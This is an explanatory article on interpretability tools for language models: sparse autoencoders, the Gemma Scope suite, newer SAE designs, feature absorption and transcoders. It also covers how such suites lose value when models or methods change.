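# How trained interpretability suites lose value when the decomposition method changes

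## What a trained interpretability suite is, and how it can lose its value

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this work relies on small auxiliary networks trained to break the model's internal numbers into parts that a person can name. Training these networks is expensive, so a few groups train many of them for one model or model family and publish them, with labels and software, for others to use. Such a published set is called an interpretability suite. Google DeepMind released an early comprehensive one, Gemma Scope, in July 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models.

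A suite can lose its value because people stop using the model it describes, or because researchers replace or abandon the technique that produced it. If new models are the main cause, it makes sense to run the same training again on each new model. If new methods are the main cause, a suite's value depends on its technique staying in use, and repeating the training on a newer model may waste money.

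### The numbers inside a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the usual architecture, as a series of layers that update one running vector per token, called the residual stream. The model first turns the token into a vector. Each layer then applies an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, the MLP. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. It holds anywhere from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of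 thousands in large ones.

An MLP multiplies its input vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the residual stream's length. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons, and there are typically four for every number in the residual stream.

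Because the nonlinear function acts on one neuron at a time, a single neuron might plausibly represent something. There is no similar reason to expect this of a single coordinate in the residual stream, because the choice of coordinates is an accident of training. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

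### Why researchers trained dictionaries

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would match one concept. Some neurons in image models do, such as those that detect curves, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

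The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) first stated it in full. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction, though a concept that is present would also register faintly as several others. This interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time.

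In the toy experiment behind this, the researchers trained a tiny network to pass five concepts of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. So superposition happens in small artificial networks, though the researchers thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

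Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition either, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. They had also tried to train models without superposition and still got neurons they could not interpret. In May 2026, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* still described superposition as a "hypothesised cause" of polysemantic neurons. The case for training dictionaries depends heavily on this hypothesis, and it would be much weaker if neurons turned out to be interpretable after all.

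### The basic sparse autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis is right. Then each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the job is to recover the list, which researchers call a dictionary. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this by learning to rebuild activations from a few active features, where a feature is one entry of the dictionary. For an activation x it computes

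f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Its output f holds one number per feature, and there are many more features than there are numbers in x. The second line, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features (the columns of W_dec), each weighted by its number in f, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to reduce

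loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term is the squared error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by the constant λ. Researchers usually fix each feature's direction at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and a dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as detectors, every entry of b_enc is −0.5, b_dec is zero and λ = 1. If only the first concept is present, at strength 3, then x = (3, 0). The detectors give 3, 0 and −1.8. Adding b_enc lowers these to 2.5, −0.5 and −2.3, and ReLU leaves f = (2.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, so the loss is 2.75. A perfect reconstruction would need f = (3, 0, 0) and would give a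 loss of 3. Because of the penalty, the loss is lower when the feature value is slightly too small, a fault that newer SAE designs are meant to correct.

When only the third concept is present, again at strength 3, x = (−1.8, −2.4). Both coordinates change, so someone reading them one at a time couldn't easily tell which concept was present, but the SAE gives f = (0, 0, 2.5) at the same loss as before. The SAE does much worse when the first and third concepts occur together. Then x = (1.2, −2.4), and each concept lowers the other's detector reading from 3 to 1.2, so f = (0.7, 0, 0.7). The squared error rises to about 4.2, which is why two coordinates can represent three concepts well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

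Bricken and colleagues did this with a one-layer transformer that had 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They chose a weak method, the SAE, because a more powerful dictionary-learning algorithm might recover structure that the model itself cannot use. An SAE has about the same power as an MLP layer.

### What Gemma Scope contains

The trained weights are the core of a suite. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B (the numbers are parameters, in billions). With two dictionary sizes at each of these three sites, that makes 156 SAEs for the 26 layers of the smaller model and 252 for the 42 layers of the larger one. The main release has somewhat more than these 408 SAEs, because it also covers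 further dictionary sizes at selected layers, three layers of the 27B model and a few SAEs for the chat version of the 9B model. The team published over 2,000 SAEs in total, counting variants with different levels of sparsity. The main release has more than 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. It also includes one set of transcoders, related networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

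Most researchers download a suite instead of training one because training takes so much computing power and storage. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced the release of the suite of the same name, reports that training it took about 15 percent of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations.

Weights alone are hard to use because an SAE learns features without labels, so a new feature has only an index number. The usual remedy is to collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common, as Google PAIR demonstrates on Gemma Scope. The website Neuronpedia publishes the resulting labels on a dashboard for each feature. For example, feature 20156 in one layer-9 dictionary for the 9B chat model has the label "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". It is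 active on about three in every 100,000 tokens and raises the model's probability of writing "Dashboard" and its variants.

The suite also includes software, tutorials and quality measurements. SAELens, an open-source library, fetches a Gemma Scope dictionary in a few lines of code, given the release, layer and size. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page gives quality measurements for one layer-12 dictionary of the 2B model. The model's prediction loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 12.44 when the activation is removed altogether. By this measure, the dictionary captures nearly all the information the model uses at that point, but this does not show that the features are the right ones.

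### One model, one site, one method

Each dictionary works in a narrow setting, which its file path specifies. Neuronpedia's page for one dictionary, *gemma-2-2b · 7-gemmascope-res-65k*, lists the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream after layer 7, a size of 65,536 features and an average of 107 active features per token. It also lists the SAE design, JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold.

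A dictionary can't be applied to another model whose activations have a different length. One trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, for example, takes exactly 2,304 numbers as input. Even when two models have the same width, their coordinates need not agree, because of the rotation argument. Transfer does sometimes work. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base 9B model reconstructed the activations of its chat version almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat version, measured by the effect on prediction loss. This is the easy case, because a chat model is trained directly from its base model.

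*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder case, transferring SAEs between models of different sizes in the same family. It learns a linear map, plus an offset, between the two models' residual streams and uses it to transfer the SAEs. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the transferred SAE did better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the 9B model. A transferred SAE can still serve as a starting point for training. In a pair of much smaller models, this cut the computation needed to reach a high-quality SAE by 30 to 50 percent.

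Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, go further by building a common space that each model joins through its own pair of linear adapters, so one dictionary can serve several models. They restrict this to compatible models. Compatibility looks all-or-nothing, because candidates scored either above 90 percent or below 5 percent on their screening test.

The labels are even more fragile, because they belong to a single training run. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites evidence that SAEs trained with different random seeds or settings often end up with different features. Someone who retrains a dictionary on the same model, at the same site and with the same method, cannot assume that feature 20156 will still be about dashboards.

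### How a suite loses value

A suite loses value when researchers have less reason to use it, even though its files don't change. Gemma Scope computes the same numbers from the same activations as it did in 2024, and Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still points Gemma 2 users to it.

Model turnover is the replacement of the model a suite was trained on. Researchers who want to study current behaviour move to a newer model, and the old dictionaries do not fit it. The same documentation page now leads with the successor, Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would switch its course material to the new suite. The switch looks like an effect of model turnover, but it is weak evidence about which change mattered, because Gemma Scope 2 changed the training method as well as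 the model.

Method turnover happens when researchers replace or abandon the technique used to make a suite, and it can happen while everyone still uses the same model. Sometimes the replacement is a better tool of the same kind. For example, David Chanin's *a bunch of matryoshka saes* offers SAEs of a newer design for the same Gemma 2 models, and SAELens loads them with the same function, so a user who switches loses little besides the old labels.

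Researchers may instead use another kind of tool to answer a different question. For example, an SAE breaks down what an activation contains, while a transcoder approximates what an MLP does to it. The older suite is still just as useful for its original question, and it loses value only to the extent that researchers come to care more about the new one.

A suite can also lose value if a simpler technique works as well. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, reported that SAEs were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. This is probably the most damaging way for a suite to lose value, because such a result counts against any future suite made the same way, for any model.

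Gemma 2 2B shows how methods can change while the model stays the same. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists Gemma Scope in July 2024, followed by three more releases within fifteen months: Chanin's SAEs in April 2025, a set of transcoders in August 2025, and a method called temporal feature analysis in October 2025. This list doesn't show that anyone stopped using the older files. Whether users had reason to stop depends on what each new tool could do that the previous one could not.

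## Newer sparse autoencoders replacing older ones

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers redesigned the SAE several times, often testing the new versions on the same few models. Each redesign kept the encoder and decoder but changed the rule for when a feature is active, the loss that training minimizes, or both. Most aimed for better reconstruction with the same number of active features, and older suites lost little value as a result. Matryoshka SAEs mattered more because they addressed a fault that can exist even when reconstruction is good.

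### Gated SAEs and shrunken values

The original SAE of Bricken and colleagues uses an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the feature values. In the earlier worked example, this penalty led the SAE to record a concept of strength 3 as 2.5, an error called shrinkage. Scaling the values back up afterwards does not fully fix the problem, because the penalty may also have distorted the directions that the SAE learned.

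Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), point out that the encoder does two jobs. It determines which features are active, and it estimates how strong they are. Only the first job needs a sparsity penalty, so the Gated SAE separates them:

f = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

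The first factor is 1 for each feature with a positive gate reading and 0 for the others. The second factor gives the strengths, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate readings. Because a jump from 0 to 1 has no slope for training to follow, the loss has a third term, which measures how well the gate readings alone rebuild x. If b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0 in the worked example, only the first feature has a positive gate reading (2.5), and its recorded value is now the full 3.

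A Gated SAE takes up to 50 percent more computation per training step, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50 percent larger dictionaries. Even so, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity, and the shrinkage disappeared. Human raters scored how easy the features were to understand, and Gated SAEs came out 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

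### TopK, BatchTopK and the number of active features

The penalty weight λ controls sparsity only indirectly. Researchers learn the L0 (the average number of features active on a token) only after training, which makes it slow to compare designs at equal sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest features on each token:

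f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

In a TopK SAE, L0 equals k, and there is no L1 penalty to shrink the feature values. With 32,768 features, an OpenAI team's TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and about as well as Gated SAEs. Their advantage over ReLU SAEs grew with dictionary size.

The team also reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training. Up to 90 percent of features died without countermeasures, but only 7 percent did in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4 with better initial weights and an extra loss term. That SAE still discarded so much information that when its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

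TopK uses the same number of features on every token, however complex the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so L0 is k only on average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, because otherwise a token's features would depend on the other tokens in the batch. BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma 2 2B activations better than TopK did. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it for every SAE it trains.

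### JumpReLU and features that are active too often

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept a penalty but gave each feature its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, so the penalty is the same for a strong feature as for a weak one. The thresholds are awkward to train because, for any single token, a tiny change in θ almost never switches a feature on or off, so the loss has no slope. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly with θ, and the team estimates its slope from readings that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

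On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs, and they were more efficient to train than either. Human raters found all three about equally interpretable. The researchers called their design a "mild improvement", and Google DeepMind used it for Gemma Scope. BatchTopK later achieved lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but k = 16 was the only setting where it did less damage to the model's predictions.

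JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that are active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these features tend to be hard to interpret. There are fewer than 80 of them in a dictionary of 131,000, or less than 0.06 percent. But 80 such features would account for at least eight of the active features on an average token, so anyone studying a single prompt would encounter them repeatedly.

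In their March 2025 update, Smith and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty, which depends only on the average frequency across features. Two features that are each active on 10 percent of tokens cost the same as one active on 19 percent and another on 1 percent. The team added a quadratic term, so that a feature active on a fraction p of tokens has a cost proportional to

p + p²/p₀

where p₀ is the frequency at which the second term overtakes the first. If p₀ is 0.1, the even pair costs 0.40 and the uneven pair 0.56.

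On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, this quadratic-frequency penalty removed nearly all the features active on more than about 10 percent of tokens and left the rest of the distribution largely unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. The team was unsure whether removing the frequent features was an improvement, because they may have a meaning that is not yet understood, and the penalty may just split each one into several rarer features that are no easier to interpret.

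### Feature absorption

Sparsity causes another fault, in which a feature stays inactive even though its concept is present. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "snake" by a direction n, at right angles and each of length one. On the word "snake", the activation is s + n. Ideally, the SAE would have a feature for each concept, and both would be active. But it can instead learn a "snake" feature that points along s + n, and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive on this word. The reconstruction is still perfect but uses one active feature instead of two, so the L1 penalty falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41). In a TopK SAE, this frees a place for another feature.

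Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They first trained a small SAE on four artificial concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only alongside another, as "snake" occurs only alongside "starts with S".

They then found it in Gemma Scope. Feature 6510 in one layer-3 dictionary looks like a "starts with S" detector, but it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its direction is about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as feature 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off feature 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed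 the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

*A is for Absorption* reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption can mislead users because a feature's label comes from the texts where the feature is most active, which can't show where it should have activated but didn't.

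### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that absorption no longer pays. They train one dictionary as a set of nested ones, like Russian dolls, and each must rebuild the activation by itself:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − (W_dec,1:m f_1:m + b_dec)‖² + α L_aux

The subscript 1:m means only the first m features are used, and L_aux is an auxiliary term of the kind used to reduce dead features. On Gemma 2 2B, the five values of m ranged from 2,048 to 65,536. For example, "starts with S" might be among the first 2,048 features and "snake" among the later ones. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on the word "snake", the smallest dictionary fails to reconstruct the "starts with S" part of the activation, and its error rises. Training therefore favors keeping the feature active.

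At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs of the same size. They also needed only one feature per first letter on average, while BatchTopK SAEs spread the same information over three. However, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK SAEs, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

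These absorption figures come only from first-letter tasks, but the team saw the same pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. A feature for female words did not activate on "Lily" in that model's ordinary SAE but did in its Matryoshka SAE.

### Whether better reconstruction means better features

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. They found that reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably predict the other results. Judged by that measure alone, Matryoshka SAEs would look slightly worse than earlier designs.

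Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven. Yet at typical sparsity levels Matryoshka was best on five of the eight measures:

- feature absorption
- sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can detect a labelled concept
- RAVEL, which tests whether changing one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, leaves other facts alone
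- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether switching off a few features removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether switching off one concept's features spares the classifiers for other concepts

The original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction and trailed on five measures, but it was comparable to the others on unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from the model). It was the best at sparse probing when L0 was above 200.

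Later work weakens part of the case for Matryoshka. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the general quality measures and advised against using SCR or TPP, which account for two of Matryoshka's five wins. On artificial data with known concepts, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. In some settings, both scores fell as training went on. The audit did not cover absorption, but the gap on that measure is so large that noise is unlikely to explain it.

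Chanin also found that most of the measures could not separate four closely related Matryoshka variants, because scores varied more by chance between training runs than between designs. Small reported gains from one SAE design to the next therefore deserve some suspicion.

### What the older suites lost

Suites of L1-penalized ReLU SAEs lost the most value. These SAEs understate feature strengths and have the worst reconstructions, so anyone who compares strengths or puts reconstructions back into the model has good reason to switch. Someone who only reads the texts on which features are active has much less reason to, since raters barely preferred the Gated features. ReLU SAEs do better at sparse probing, but this matters little in practice because a linear probe usually detects a known concept better than an SAE does.

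TopK suites, such as OpenAI's for GPT-2 small and *Llama Scope* (2024) for Llama 3.1 8B, stayed about as useful as before. BatchTopK improves on their reconstructions, but probably not by enough to justify retraining them and losing the existing labels.

Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs still reconstruct well and remain good for exploring what a model might be representing. They are worse for any use that treats an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent, such as checking a model for signs of deception. This weakness is greatest in the widest dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues compared Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million features and found that reconstruction improved with size while feature absorption got worse.

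Gemma Scope's SAEs had feature absorption from the start, and researchers documented it within about two months of the release. Gemma 2 was still current then, so a change of model did not cause this loss. Matryoshka SAEs later offered a partial remedy for the same models, and Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. But as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, nested training does not guarantee that the same features reappear across training runs or sparsity levels, so each new suite still needs new labels.

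## From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE breaks an activation into features, but it does not show how the model computed that activation. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, and another feature after the MLP is active on the same text. A researcher can switch off the first feature and see whether the second disappears, but the result holds only for that prompt. On other prompts, English surnames might activate the second feature too, or Polish surnames might not activate it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses this example to argue for the transcoder, a tool that approximates what the MLP does.

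### Why SAE features have no fixed connection through an MLP

The difficulty comes from the MLP's nonlinear function. For example, an MLP might have two neurons and receive two SAE features as input, with strengths A and B. One neuron computes ReLU(A − B) and the other computes ReLU(B − A). Both write in the same direction, so the output has strength |A − B|, and an SAE trained on that output could represent it with a single feature, C.

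If A = 3 and B = 1, then C = 2, and raising A by 0.1 raises C by 0.1. If A = 1 and B = 3, C is still 2, but raising A by 0.1 lowers C by 0.1. The connection from A to C is +1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. Averaging the two gives zero, which would wrongly suggest that A has no effect.

A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and an SAE feature typically combines a great many of them. The usual way to estimate how much an earlier feature z contributes to a later feature z′ is to multiply its activation by a slope:

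contribution = z × ∂z′/∂z

Both factors change with the prompt, so this can explain one output but can't give a general rule about the model.

The problem may be milder in real models than in the toy case. *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* reports that linear rules could predict many features across an MLP in Pythia-70M, a small open model. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) kept SAEs on both sides of the MLP and trained each pair together, with a penalty on the slopes between their active features. Each output feature then depended strongly on fewer input features, and the relation between the two sets was mostly linear. But this method also requires new training, so it does not preserve the value of the SAEs in an existing suite.

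### How a transcoder works

A basic transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a basic SAE. Only the training target differs. For an MLP input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and training reduces

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

An SAE's loss compares its output with its input, x. The transcoder is in effect a substitute MLP, much wider than the original but with few active units on any token. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which is the direction it writes to the residual stream.

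For the toy MLP, a transcoder could learn one feature for ReLU(A − B) and another for ReLU(B − A). The nonlinearity is still there, but it is now inside the features. What lies between a feature and the features of later layers is mostly addition, because the residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers have written. If feature i has decoder vector d_i and a later feature j has encoder vector e_j, the direct contribution of i to j is

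z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i depends on the prompt, but the dot product d_i · e_j depends only on the trained weights, so anyone who has them can compute it without running the model.

Suppose both features in the toy transcoder write along (0.6, 0.8), and a feature in a later layer has encoder vector (2, 0.5). The weight from each feature to the later one is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. When A = 3 and B = 1, the first feature has activation 2 and contributes 3.2. When A = 1 and B = 3, the first feature contributes nothing and the second contributes 3.2. The weight is 1.6 on both prompts, whereas the connection from A to C changed sign. A feature that writes along (−0.8, 0.6) would have a weight of −1.3, so its contribution to the later feature would be negative whenever it is active.

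This weight covers only the direct route at a single token. To find longer routes, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep its largest contributors, and repeat the search from each of those. They extend the calculation to routes through attention but treat the attention pattern as given, so the method does not explain why the model attends to one token rather than another.

The weight also belongs to the transcoder, so it describes the model only if the transcoder computes its output much as the MLP does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B this similarity came almost entirely from features that closely match single neurons.

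### Testing transcoders on small models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They took 50 random features from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's inputs, then looked for a pattern in each one without knowing which method produced it. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, too small a difference to favor either method. But 16 of the 38 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

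To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced one MLP with each transcoder and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose. They did the same with the reconstructions of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. At a given L0, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both methods, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

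They also tested whether they could infer what a feature does from the weights before reading the texts that activate it. For feature 355 in a GPT-2 small transcoder, the main contributors at the current token were features that respond to semicolons. Those at earlier tokens respond to surnames, to years such as 1973, and to an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons inside citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts confirmed it.

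Their most detailed case was the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce some behavior, and this one makes the model more likely to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37 than with a lower one. Hanna and colleagues had already shown that the MLP in layer 10 is important to this behavior and had studied its neurons. The explanation was simpler with the transcoder, because a few features each respond to a range of years and raise the probability of later years.

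To compare the two accounts, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied across 100 such prompts, kept the top k, and set the rest to zero. For k below 24, the features preserved the model's preference for later years better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced that preference, perhaps because it raised all years about equally. Even without that feature, the transcoder did not fully match the original model. The transcoder therefore gave a short, approximate description of the circuit, but the researchers had to find and remove a bad feature by hand.

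### Skip transcoders and a larger comparison

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, replaced the L1 penalty with TopK and added a direct linear path from input to output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

They call this a skip transcoder. An MLP's behavior is partly linear, and W_skip can handle that part without using up any features.

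Paulo and colleagues scored interpretability automatically. A language model labelled each feature and then used the label to predict where else the feature would be active. In the detection test, it judged whether whole passages activated the feature, and in the fuzzing test, it judged whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that did. The table shows results with 32 active features per token. The paper did not report results for plain transcoders on Gemma.

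| Model | Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-160M | Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | Increase in prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fuzzing accuracy | 80.5% | – | 84.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Detection accuracy | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Increase in prediction loss | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

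The plain transcoder's features were easier to explain than the SAE's, but it did slightly more damage to the model's predictions. Only the skip transcoder beat the SAE on both measures. Part of that gain comes from the skip path, which contains no features, and Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of its matrix, W_skip, to future work.

The Gemma comparison probably overstates the skip transcoder's advantage. In the four layers tested, the SAEs explained only 17 to 22 percent of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67 to 82 percent for the skip transcoders, so the SAEs look like a weak baseline. The two were much closer on Pythia-160M.

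Transcoders did not fix the faults that newer SAE designs address. Results on feature absorption were noisy, and neither method was consistently better. Paulo and colleagues point out that a transcoder changes only the training target, so improvements such as Matryoshka training could help both transcoders and SAEs.

Automated scores can't show whether a method has found the units that a model uses. To test whether methods find them, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model with known units. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, and exactly 8 are active on any token. Most of the neurons are easy to interpret. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder of matching size and sparsity on one MLP, then compared the learned decoder vectors with the directions that the MLP's neurons write.

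The average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match (1 would be perfect) was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder's error was also 3.8 times lower, which is surprising because the SAE receives the vector it has to rebuild, while the transcoder has to predict it from something else. Korznikov and colleagues think an SAE can reach a low error using directions that help reconstruction but play no part in the computation, and that a transcoder has less freedom to do so.

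This is the best evidence that transcoders are better for studying MLPs, but it comes from a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and that model's MLPs have almost the same form as a transcoder. The transcoder still did better when its sparsity rule differed from the model's. A similarity of 0.71 also means the transcoder recovered many directions only roughly.

### Why an SAE cannot become a transcoder without retraining

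An SAE can't be converted into a transcoder just by feeding it different activations, even if the two have exactly the same shape. In the toy MLP, for example, an SAE trained on the MLP's output already has useful decoder directions, but its encoder takes the MLP's output, while a transcoder's encoder has to take the MLP's input.

Feature C's encoder can't be moved to the input side, because no single linear reading of A and B, plus an offset, equals |A − B| after ReLU. Such a reading would have to be 1 when only A is present at strength 1, 1 when only B is, and zero or less when neither is. It would then be at least 2 when both are present, but C should be 0 there. The transcoder needs two features where the SAE had one, so the dictionary has to change as well as the encoder.

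An SAE trained on the MLP's input encodes the right vector, but its decoder reconstructs that vector instead of predicting the MLP's output. We also can't join its encoder to the decoder of an SAE trained on the MLP's output, because the two SAEs' features do not correspond one to one. The old weights could at most serve as a starting point for new training, and the old labels would no longer be reliable.

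Paulo and colleagues suggest adding the identity matrix to W_skip as an easy way to convert a transcoder toward the residual stream. The transcoder then predicts the MLP's input plus its output, which is roughly what the residual stream holds after the MLP. But the input passes straight through the skip path, so the features still describe only what this MLP adds.

### What SAEs are still needed for

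A researcher who wants to know what the residual stream holds at some point, whichever part of the model wrote it, still needs an SAE or a probe. Paulo and colleagues could not apply SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests to transcoders, because those tests need features that capture everything in the residual stream at a given position.

SAEs also remain common for steering (changing a model's behavior by altering its activations, often by adding a feature's direction). *LangFIR* (2026) uses residual-stream SAEs to control which language a model writes in, and notes that most earlier steering methods also act on the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that when researchers use labelled datasets to label the features, Gemma Scope's SAEs steer much better than earlier tests suggested, though still not quite as well as prompting the model.

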